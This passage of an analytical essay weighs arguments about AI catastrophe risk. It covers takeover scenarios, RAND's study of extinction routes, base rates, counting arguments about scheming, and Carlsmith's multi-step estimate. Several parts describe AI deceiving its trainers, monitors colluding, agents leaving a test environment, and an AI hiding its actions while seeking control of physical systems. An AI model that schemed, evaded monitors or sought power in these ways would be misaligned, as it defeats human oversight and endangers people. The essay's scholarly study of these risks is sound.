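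Kraus thinks the book leaves three matters open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. He doubts the comparison with evolution, because no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on AI too weak to kill anyone reveal little about AI that could, much as tests on Earth can't guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Their reply assumes a sharp break between AI that people can study safely and AI that could kill them all, and Kraus finds no good argument for this in the book. Without such a break, engineers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

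He also finds the book's story of a takeover too convenient. Its AI, Sable, can solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, but its makers do no real safety testing. When Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, nobody suspects an AI. Better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would have hindered Sable, as would other AI systems that monitored its messages. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such systems to collude with each other instead, which again depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

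Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus considers that much confidence premature, and he reaches this view without questioning whether superintelligence is possible. A sceptic who only wants to dispute the 99.5% therefore doesn't need to argue that we are uncertain how capable AI can become.

### Routes that need less

An AI system about as good as a human professional could still be dangerous if many copies ran at once. Suppose a company runs a million copies around the clock, each working ten times as fast as a person. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the copies would do as much work as 42 million employees, which is close to the size of the German workforce. In practice they would achieve less, because some work has to wait for experiments or for people, and a million identical copies may all overlook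 the same thing.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can struggle to control systems much more limited than a superintelligence if those systems run at sufficient scale or influence important decisions. If essential institutions all rely on the same model, they may also fail at the same time. Present systems can already act together in ways their developers did not intend. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which Mounk discusses in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, many AI agents left a closed test environment and coordinated with one another.

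Misuse requires even less capability, because a human supplies the motive and much of the planning. Suppose 10,000 people want to kill as many others as they can, and one of them has the expertise to make a biological weapon. If AI gave that expertise to one in a hundred of them, 100 would have it, even if the AI knew nothing that specialists didn't already know. These numbers are invented, and the example overstates the danger in one respect, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can intervene there too. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential* on a series of exercises about a viral threat in a world with advanced AI, and their proposals include better biological surveillance and early warning.

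Cyberattacks are a less direct route to mass death. An attacker with AI might cut off a region's electricity or water, but the number of deaths would depend on how long the outage lasted and how well people had prepared for it.

War is another possibility. A report from the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that automated systems could cause unintended escalation by miscalculating or by undermining nuclear deterrence. Limited capabilities could increase this risk. A system that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile is dangerous because generals trust it too much, and a more capable system might make fewer such mistakes.

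These routes make premise 2 false for some forecasts of mass death. They give less support to forecasts of extinction like Hubinger's. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that extinction needs its own argument, because people live far apart in very different conditions and some might adapt even after a global disaster. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody could stop the process and why no group would survive it.

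Humans might permanently lose control without a disaster. Governments and companies could hand one decision after another to AI until people had no realistic way to take them back. AI would only have to be good enough to make delegating tempting. But delegation can be reversible, so anyone who forecasts permanent loss has to explain why people could not take those decisions back.

### Capability without power

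Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising, and their scepticism doesn't depend on those capabilities having a low limit. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. For example, a brilliant prisoner has very little power.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feared sequence in which capability gives AI power, and power then leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on alignment, hoping the system will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting that power.

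They think ordinary business practice helps with this. Organisations usually test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Engineers can also give a system access only to what it needs for its task, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Companies that neglect safety may suffer commercially. Among developers of self-driving cars, Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead.

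They apply similar reasoning to misuse. They would rely mainly on email filters, secure browsers and trained staff to protect against phishing, because a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's. They would put the main checks against biological weapons at the stages where an attacker has to obtain materials. AI can strengthen such defences, for instance by finding flaws in software before attackers do.

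This argument is good for careless or clumsy systems, but weaker for a system that behaves well in tests and badly once it has power, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. People would give such a system more power because it had performed well. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to detect it. They may be right, but the argument then depends on how good those methods become. A system that is good at hacking might also gain access that nobody had granted it. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument does not cover the risk of accidental nuclear escalation.

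They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could help to settle it. This uncertainty is separate from uncertainty about how capable AI can become. Researchers could discover that AI will become vastly more capable and still not know whether people can limit its power.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, is another sceptic who doesn't assume that AI's capabilities will stay limited. In his conversation with Mounk he puts extinction by AI in the same category as an alien invasion, although he has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. He considers biological warfare and possibly nuclear war to be real existential risks. But AI could contribute to either, so someone who takes those risks seriously can't entirely dismiss the risk from AI.

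### How hard is extinction?

Marcus, in his post of 10 September 2026, also grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. He doesn't believe that they are trying to take over the world, or will be soon. Even if they were, and nobody could unplug them, he thinks someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He calls the best attempt he knows of, by Yudkowsky and Soares, weak and unconvincing. He complains that people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, although they are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines.

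Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that nobody can list the winning moves of the chess engine Stockfish in advance either. The strength of that answer depends on how good the comparison with chess is. If we don't know whether a superintelligence would start with enough resources to win, it helps to examine what particular routes to extinction would require.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with an engineer and a mathematician. RAND published the report in May 2025, and Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The three researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered three scenarios, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether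 it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

- In a nuclear war, an AI might launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The team concluded that some people would probably survive, because humans are too dispersed to target, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland.
- Engineered pathogens were a plausible threat. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be nearly 100% lethal. An AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
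- Ordinary climate change would leave somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would not, and that is less than the mass of plastic that people produce in a year. An AI would have to arrange their manufacture without anyone stopping it.

The recovery threshold makes extinction much harder to cause than mass death. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99995% of the world's 8.2 billion people to leave fewer than 4,000 survivors.

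The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's findings on each scenario. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out extinction by pathogens. They called the gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they were unsure how AI would help release them. They also warned that methods could work in combination. A pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres, and a small remnant of humanity might die out in a later natural disaster.

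Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Only some of these require great intelligence. A human could supply the objective, and a careless company or government could give the AI much of the control. Running power stations and data centres without people seems to require much greater capability, including in robotics, though this matters less for the gases, which would stay in the atmosphere for centuries after the machines had stopped. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

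This is decent evidence that extinction would be difficult by known means. It is much weaker evidence about means that only a superintelligence could discover, which are the ones Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most. It also doesn't show that control would be hard to lose. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about 9 million, surrendered. An AI that could force a surrender would not need to kill everyone to take control, and it would have plenty of time to kill them later if it tried to.

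### The ceiling and the safeguards

Whether a catastrophe happens depends on the ceiling on AI capabilities and on safeguards, which include alignment, limits on what AI can access, and defences such as disease surveillance. In the table, a "low" ceiling means current methods stall at about human level, and a "high" ceiling means they go far beyond it.

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
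| Low ceiling | Accidents, crime and job losses, but no catastrophe | Mass death through misuse or war, or a gradual loss of control; extinction unlikely |
| High ceiling | Very capable AI that people have kept from gaining dangerous power | Loss of control, and possibly extinction |

Which row we are in depends on how capable AI can become, which is unknown. If researchers showed that current methods will stall, they would rule out the bottom row, including the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but not the top right cell, where people misuse AI of about human level or trust it too much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* accordingly examines global risks from AI both as a normal technology and as an autonomous power.

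Someone who is confident that the safeguards will hold has no need to know the ceiling, since neither cell on the left contains a catastrophe. But that confidence may itself depend on the ceiling, because a safeguard that stops a mediocre hacker may not stop an excellent one. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do at time *t*, and C_control is people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. Neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G, but the formula shows why risk doesn't depend on capability alone. Very capable AI need not be catastrophic, because the gap stays the same if control improves as fast as capability. But the gap may already be too wide in some places, such as a laboratory with poor security or an army that trusts its warning system too much, and these might remain unsafe even if capability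 stalled tomorrow.

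## Does not knowing the outcome make catastrophe unlikely?

The best-known argument that ignorance about AI should make people less worried comes from a March 2023 blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen. The replies to his post are still the clearest attempts to explain what is wrong with that argument.

### Cowen's argument

Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, starts with the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea this would happen, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era knew where it would lead. People can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, but Cowen thinks nobody can predict the later ones, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and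 your next-door neighbour.

He concludes that every specific scenario is "pretty unlikely", including extinction by AI. Extinction is a distant possibility, but so is any other future someone might describe, so its mere possibility shouldn't impress us much.

Cowen also explains why clever people end up so worried. Destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe. Explaining how civilisation carries on means showing how a great many things will keep fitting together, while the case for destruction is simple to state. So people who argue about the future from a blank slate become more pessimistic the longer they go on, and they mistake their pessimism for foresight.

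Finally, Cowen argues that Americans have lived through decades without radical technological change, but that this period is ending whatever anyone does. Since we will face radical uncertainty anyway, he thinks we may as well get some benefit from it. This argument is about what to do, and has no bearing on how likely extinction is. Cowen also supports precautions such as alignment work, some of which he has funded.

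Cowen's point about description is a good one. People asked how the vase on their shelf might break this year can list a cat, a child, an earthquake and a careless guest, while the alternative is just that it stays on the shelf. Most vases survive the year, and someone who had spent an hour listing accidents would probably overestimate the risk. But we know that most vases survive because we have seen a lot of them. Cowen gives a reason to lower an estimate reached by imagining disasters, but he doesn't show how far to lower it, and his point doesn't affect estimates reached in other ways.

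He also doesn't keep to his own agnosticism. In the same post he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of forecast he says nobody can make. "Pretty unlikely" also expresses a low credence. Someone who really had no idea would suspend judgement about both extinction and the good outcome.

### The "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy"

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He reduced Cowen's argument to two steps: we have no idea what will happen, therefore it'll be fine. Alexander put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, so he also thought that people would probably survive. He objected to the "therefore" because he couldn't work out what was supposed to justify it, and he tried three possibilities.

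Perhaps Cowen meant that the base rate is low: things almost never wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence we should keep our probability of catastrophe close to zero. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship, 100 miles long, on its way to Earth. Few people would be reassured by the fact that no starship has ever killed anyone.

Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of a great many possible futures. If there were 100, each equally likely, its chance would be 1%. But the same reasoning would apply to the aliens, who might want to study us, buy some uranium or convert us to their religion, or might have died long ago. The estimated danger to Earth would then fall whenever someone thought of another possibility, even with no new evidence about the aliens.

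The last possibility is a rule that anything nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander thinks doctors followed this rule when the new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan. They found no studies of whether it spread between people and announced that there was no evidence that it did, although there was also no evidence that it didn't.

The argument about many futures is the closest of the three to what Cowen wrote, but it fails. Suppose there are 1,000 detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.1%. Every one of them is pretty unlikely, as Cowen says. But the chance of extinction is 20% if everybody dies in 200 of them, and 0.2% if everybody dies in two. Cowen's premise is true in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which one we are in.

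Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger who answered Cowen, thinks that people die in a large share of possible futures. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks the outcome is predictable even if the route is not. If people build something smarter and faster than they are that can copy itself, he expects it to take control by default. He points out that someone who watched the first humans use fire could have correctly predicted, without knowing the details, that they would come to dominate the Earth at the expense of whatever other animals valued. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can foresee anything, but Mowshowitz picked his example knowing how it turned out, and plenty of other broad forecasts have failed.

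### Which past cases count?

Forecasters use base rates, and they are usually right to. The difficulty is choosing the *reference class*, the set of past cases they use to estimate how likely a new event is. Alexander offers two for AI. The first is the hundred or so major inventions people have made since they began farming, none of which has killed everyone. The second is the dozen or so times he counts when one humanlike species gave rise to a more intelligent one. He says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time.

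An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, turns such records into probabilities. If something has happened *k* times in *n* cases, the chance that it happens next time is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The same formula, applied to real history in both cases, gives 1/102 (about 1%) for inventions and 13/14 (about 93%) for successor species.

Neither class fits well. Inventions don't usually act on their own, which is what worries people about advanced AI. Alexander's species are dubious in a different way, because a population that slowly evolves into its successor hasn't been killed by it. (Neanderthals are a better example of a rival that modern humans replaced, and even they left some of their DNA in people alive today.)

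In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts Cowen's request for historical reasoning and suggests weapons as the comparison. He asks what 100 million of the world's smartest researchers could do if they worked on a bioweapon. He thinks human-level AI would be equivalent to that, and so would be the most powerful weapon ever made. The history of weapons includes some alarming accidents, such as stray geese nearly setting off nuclear warning systems during the Cold War, but no weapon has caused human extinction. That history therefore supports his demand for reliable control over AI better than it supports any particular probability. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years, without showing a calculation.

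Choosing between the reference classes requires knowing which features of the past cases produced the outcome. A life insurer sorts its customers by age rather than surname because age affects when people die. For AI, the features that matter might be whether it acts on its own, whether it pursues things that people also need, and whether people can switch it off. Inventions are a reasonable class if the AI is a tool that does what its users ask, but a poor one if it is a superintelligence with goals of its own. So anyone who chooses a base rate has already taken a view on how AI will behave, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

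Aschenbrenner also objects to the claim that AI is unpredictable. A year earlier, Cowen had said that forecasts of human-level AI made his head hurt, and then AI improved much faster than he expected. Many of the people who had foreseen this were building the systems, and many were worried. According to Aschenbrenner, quite a few had also bet on their forecasts by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

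Cowen was still pressing the point in September 2026, when he challenged people who worry about AI to make forecasts that others could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answers that they had been giving bullish investment advice for years. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this might kill everyone, but only the first belief is much use to an investor. Their profits are decent evidence that AI will become powerful, but can't be evidence that it might kill everyone, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

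### Dividing up the possibilities

Alexander ended his reply by proposing his own rule, that you should give a probability of 50% to any statement you are totally uncertain about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". He added that anyone who gives a different number is relying on something besides uncertainty and should present a case for it.

This is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. It can give contradictory probabilities when applied to more than one question. If we say there is a 50% chance that a bloxor is red, a 50% chance that it is blue and a 50% chance that it is yellow, the total is 150%, which is impossible if a bloxor can have only one colour.

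The same thing happens with AI. If the possibilities are "extinction" and "no extinction", each gets 50%. But we could just as well list four: extinction, a permanent loss of control that people survive, mass death without either, and no catastrophe. Extinction then gets 25%, and catastrophe of some kind gets 75%. An optimist could split "no catastrophe" into ten varieties, which makes 13 possibilities and brings extinction below 8%. Alexander saw that listing more kinds of alien doesn't make a starship safer, but his 50% depends on the choice of list in the same way, because it comes from using the shortest list, with only two possibilities.

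This means that an estimate of 50% has to be justified, just as an estimate of 1% does. It doesn't affect his estimate of 33%, which he says he reached by thinking about the question for a long time.

Indifference also fails with quantities, because the answer depends on how we divide up the range. Suppose we know only that the best AI system of 2030 will have a time horizon between 1 hour and 10,000 hours, and that such systems become dangerous at 1,000 hours. If every number of hours is equally likely, the chance of danger is 90%. If every doubling is equally likely, it is 25%, because only the last three or so of about 13 doublings lie above 1,000 hours. We know exactly as much in both cases. Time horizons have grown by doubling, which is a good reason to prefer the second calculation, but anyone who uses that reason is relying on evidence about AI rather than on indifference.

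### Pessimists who count

Pessimists make this mistake too. In his reply to Cowen, Mowshowitz says that if we know nothing, we should notice that few possible arrangements of matter, or possible minds and their values, would suit us. This is a *counting argument*, which concludes that a bad outcome will probably happen because there are far more bad possibilities than good ones.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, compares this reasoning to an old puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge. Someone draws a random straight line across the circle, from edge to edge. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

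- Pick the two ends of the line at random on the edge, and the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and the answer is 1/2.
- Pick the midpoint of the line at random anywhere inside the circle, and the answer is 1/4.

A "random" line has no definite meaning until someone explains how to draw it. Similarly, asking how likely a random AI is to have deadly goals makes no sense without some account of how AI gets its goals. In the discussion under the post, a critic objects that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of possible goals one chose. The post's author replies that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, because most would produce a blob of brain. Real animals that clever often have legs because evolution favoured legs.

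In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the pessimists to creationists, who calculate that a working protein would almost never assemble itself by chance. Evolution instead makes small changes to proteins that already work. AI developers also start from existing material, namely earlier models and an enormous amount of human writing. Gyges concludes that the whole case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is essentially a counting argument.

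That objection goes too far. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution is about a selection process that missed its target. It may be a bad comparison, but it doesn't depend on counting possible minds. Gyges's objection is stronger against the claim, which he quotes from the same side of the debate, that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it. It is hard to see what could support so strong a claim except the size of the space of possible minds.

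The most detailed critique is Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They discuss deceptive alignment, which they call *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had set out a counting argument for expecting scheming, on which there are more possible schemers than models that honestly try to do what their trainers want. An honest model needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any goal, since faking good behaviour would serve nearly all of them.

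Belrose and Pope answer with a parody, a counting argument about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and in the experiment they cite, researchers trained the network on 992 of them. It could have learned those 992 answers and given arbitrary answers for the rest. The functions that do this outnumber the ones that can add by a factor too large for ordinary mathematical software to handle. The counting argument therefore implies that the network will memorise its examples and fail on the other pairs, but in reality networks do learn to add.

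Another team showed that the bad networks exist by deliberately training some to do perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Such networks are close to the ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. In one experiment, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, even though it was surrounded by bad networks that scored below 53%.

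This shows that a type of outcome isn't more likely just because it includes more possibilities. People who still worry about scheming have one good reply from a commenter on the essay, who argues that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. A network has billions of adjustable numbers, and far more settings of those numbers produce a simple function than a complicated one. Someone who counts settings would expect networks to learn addition, but might still expect them to acquire unintended goals, because many of those goals are simple too.

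The other reply is that networks that memorise fail on new examples, whereas a competent schemer would pass any test it recognised as a test. The success of ordinary training therefore can't show that there are no schemers. The commenter concedes that this argument applies only to AI clever enough to scheme, and hardly at all to the simple systems in most experiments.

The same discussion includes one of those simple systems, an AI that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right and ignore the coin. So training can instil the wrong goal. But the problem went away when the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games. One wouldn't expect that if the AI's goal were a random draw from a vast number of goals that fitted its training.

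Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their criticism of the counting argument can't support this number. If a bad argument for scheming fails, we are left with whatever we should have believed without it, and getting from there to 0.1% takes evidence against scheming. They do offer some, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to switch its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue. But they give these reasons in a few lines and promise to return to them. Carlsmith told them that he preferred a weaker version of his argument, which he admitted was "not especially principled". In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training wouldn't produce one.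 This is vague, but it is easier to defend than an estimate of 0.1%.

Even if scheming or some other failure gives an AI the wrong goals, the case for catastrophe is still incomplete. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that an AI's goals may drift somewhat from the intended ones in new situations, but finds no good argument that they would drift far enough to cause a disaster. Informal arguments for catastrophe have persuaded few opponents, so some theorists have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power.

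### What more uncertainty does to a forecast

A simple model shows what uncertainty about capability can do. Suppose that AI capability in some future year has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean μ is the forecaster's best guess. Its standard deviation σ measures how unsure the forecaster is, and about two thirds of the probability lies within one σ of the best guess. The units are arbitrary. Capability becomes dangerous at 2, so

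P(danger) = 1 − Φ((2 − μ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x.

| Best guess (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance of dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 0 | 2 | 15.9% |
| 0 | 4 | 30.9% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 84.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 59.9% |

A forecaster whose best guess is 0 expects AI to fall short of the danger line. As she becomes less sure, her bell curve widens and more of it lies past the line, so the chance of danger rises. A forecaster whose best guess is 3 expects AI to cross the line, so becoming less sure lowers his estimate of the danger. Cowen's sort of agnosticism should therefore make optimists more worried and pessimists less worried.

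If σ keeps growing, both forecasters end up near 50%. That figure comes from the symmetry of the bell curve, so it doesn't vindicate Alexander's rule. A lopsided curve can give a different figure. With the exponential distribution, a common example, stretching the curve around its mean brings the chance to about 37%.

Nobody knows exactly where the danger line is, either. If the forecasters' estimates of its position centre on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, that uncertainty works like extra uncertainty about capability. At σ = 1, the optimist's probability rises from 2.3% to 7.9% and the pessimist's falls from 84.1% to 76.0%.

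Dangerous capability also may not lead to catastrophe, because safeguards may hold. If safeguards fail one time in ten, the optimist's 2.3% and 30.9% chances of dangerous capability become chances of catastrophe of about 0.2% and 3.1%. The second is still more than ten times the first, and they differ only in how sure she is about capability.

In the model, a forecaster who is very uncertain about AI capabilities (σ = 4) can be confident about the outcome only if their best guess is far from the danger line. To put the chance of dangerous capability at 0.1%, they need a best guess of about −10, which is 12 units below the line, and to put it at 99.5%, they need one of about 12, which is 10 units above. Either guess would need strong evidence, and the fact that nobody knows how capable AI will become doesn't provide it.

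## Do many uncertain steps add up to a low risk?

Someone who accepts that AI may become very capable can still think a catastrophe unlikely, because a catastrophe would require more than capable AI. People would also have to build the dangerous kind of system, fail to align it, release it anyway and then fail to stop it. Sceptics argue that since each of these steps is uncertain, the chance that all of them happen must be small.

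If a catastrophe happens only when the events A₁ to Aₙ all happen, then its probability is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". No factor can be above 1, so an extra step can lower the product but never raise it. How low it gets depends on the numbers. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 90% give 53%. Every one of these steps is uncertain, so pointing out that there are many uncertain steps isn't enough. The sceptic also needs evidence about how likely each one is.

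### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known attempt to put numbers on the steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems nobody can control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, including a permanent loss of control that people survive.

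He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

| Step (by 2070) | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
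| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Only step 1 is directly about how capable AI can become. If we were sure of it, the total would be 7.9%. Doubts about capability alone would bring the total down to 1.6% only if we put step 1 at 20%. Steps 3, 4 and 5 lower the total more, since the chance that all three hold is only about 10%. Carlsmith thought people might find it fairly easy to build systems that don't seek power, or might correct the ones that do. A sceptic who quotes Carlsmith's 5% is therefore relying mostly on Carlsmith's guesses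 about alignment and human competence, and much less on uncertainty about how capable AI can become.

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. Optimistic values for every step gave him about 1%, and pessimistic values gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022, a year after he released the report, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't say in the note which steps had changed, but small changes would have been enough. For example, 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% for the first five steps, with the last step unchanged, give 10.4%.

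### "Dissolving" the risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, written by a health economist in 2022, argues that single numbers like Carlsmith's hide important uncertainty. Its method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. People had expected the galaxy to be full of civilisations because they multiplied their best guesses about planets, life and intelligence. These guesses are so uncertain that one of the factors could easily be tiny, so an empty sky is no surprise.

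To apply this to AI, he surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's steps, but asked people to assume that human-level AI had been invented, and dropped the 2070 deadline. When he averaged the answers for each step and multiplied the averages, he got a risk of 18.7%. When he asked people for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

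He then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took one person's answer at random for step one, another's for step two and so on, and multiplied them. The results were mostly much lower than 18.7%, because one low answer makes the product low and a high answer elsewhere can't raise it again. For example, four answers of 60% multiply to 13%. A fifth answer of 10% reduces this to 1.3%, and a sixth of 100% leaves it unchanged.

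The risk was below 3% in about 51% of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5%. He summarised them with a best estimate of 1.6%, but he thought the more important result was that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

That majority is very small. When he used only the experts' answers, or adjusted versions of the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the simulations gave a risk below 3%. On those figures, we probably don't live in a low-risk world.

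### Which average?

The 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1/4. To find the geometric mean of *n* odds, you multiply them together, take the *n*th root, and turn the result back into a probability. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is the sum of the probabilities divided by *n*, and it can be very different from the geometric mean.

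Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and we think each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. That makes four equally likely cases.

| First step | Second step | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 99% | 98.01% |

The arithmetic mean of the last column is 25%, the median is 0.99%, and the geometric mean of odds is 2.6%.

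To judge what world we are probably in, we should look at the median. The chance of catastrophe is below 1% in three of the four cases, so we are probably in a low-risk world. But if we have to decide what to do without knowing which case is ours, we should use the mean, which is 25%. Suppose you have four tins of fish that look the same. Three are almost certainly safe, and the fourth has a 98% chance of poisoning you. A tin you pick at random is probably safe, but it has about a 25% chance of poisoning you, so you shouldn't eat it.

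The median and the spread of cases become useful if you can learn more before you choose. A test that identifies the bad tin would let you eat the other three. If every tin had the same 25% chance of poisoning you, there would be no bad tin to find. The essay similarly recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, which is good advice whichever average you prefer.

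If the simulations represent worlds we might live in, 1.6% can't be the overall probability of catastrophe, because the 5% of simulations with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%. Critics made this objection in the discussion under the essay, and the arithmetic mean of the risk across all the simulations was a little under 10%.

The economist replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to combine forecasts from different people. It gives weight to the difference between a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 0.1%, which barely affects an ordinary average. But in that case each simulation represents an imaginary forecaster with opinions borrowed from several real ones, rather than a possible world, so counting simulations can't tell us what kind of world we probably live in. The result also depends heavily on the order of the calculation. The 18.7%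 came from taking the geometric mean for each step and then multiplying. Multiplying first and then taking the geometric mean gave 1.6% from the same survey.

The method worked better for aliens because the question there was whether we should be surprised to see none when the average estimate is high. The essay quotes an example from Scott Alexander in which God tosses a coin to decide whether to create 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none, because the chance of that is 50%. The 50% is itself the arithmetic mean of two cases, one in which the chance that we are alone is 100% and one in which it is 0%. A probability of catastrophe is also an average of probabilities, whereas the 5 billion is an average number of civilisations.

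The economist still thought AI risk was worth acting on. He wrote that most measures against it that had been justified before his result would still be justified, and that he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation had a 1.6% chance of killing him.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

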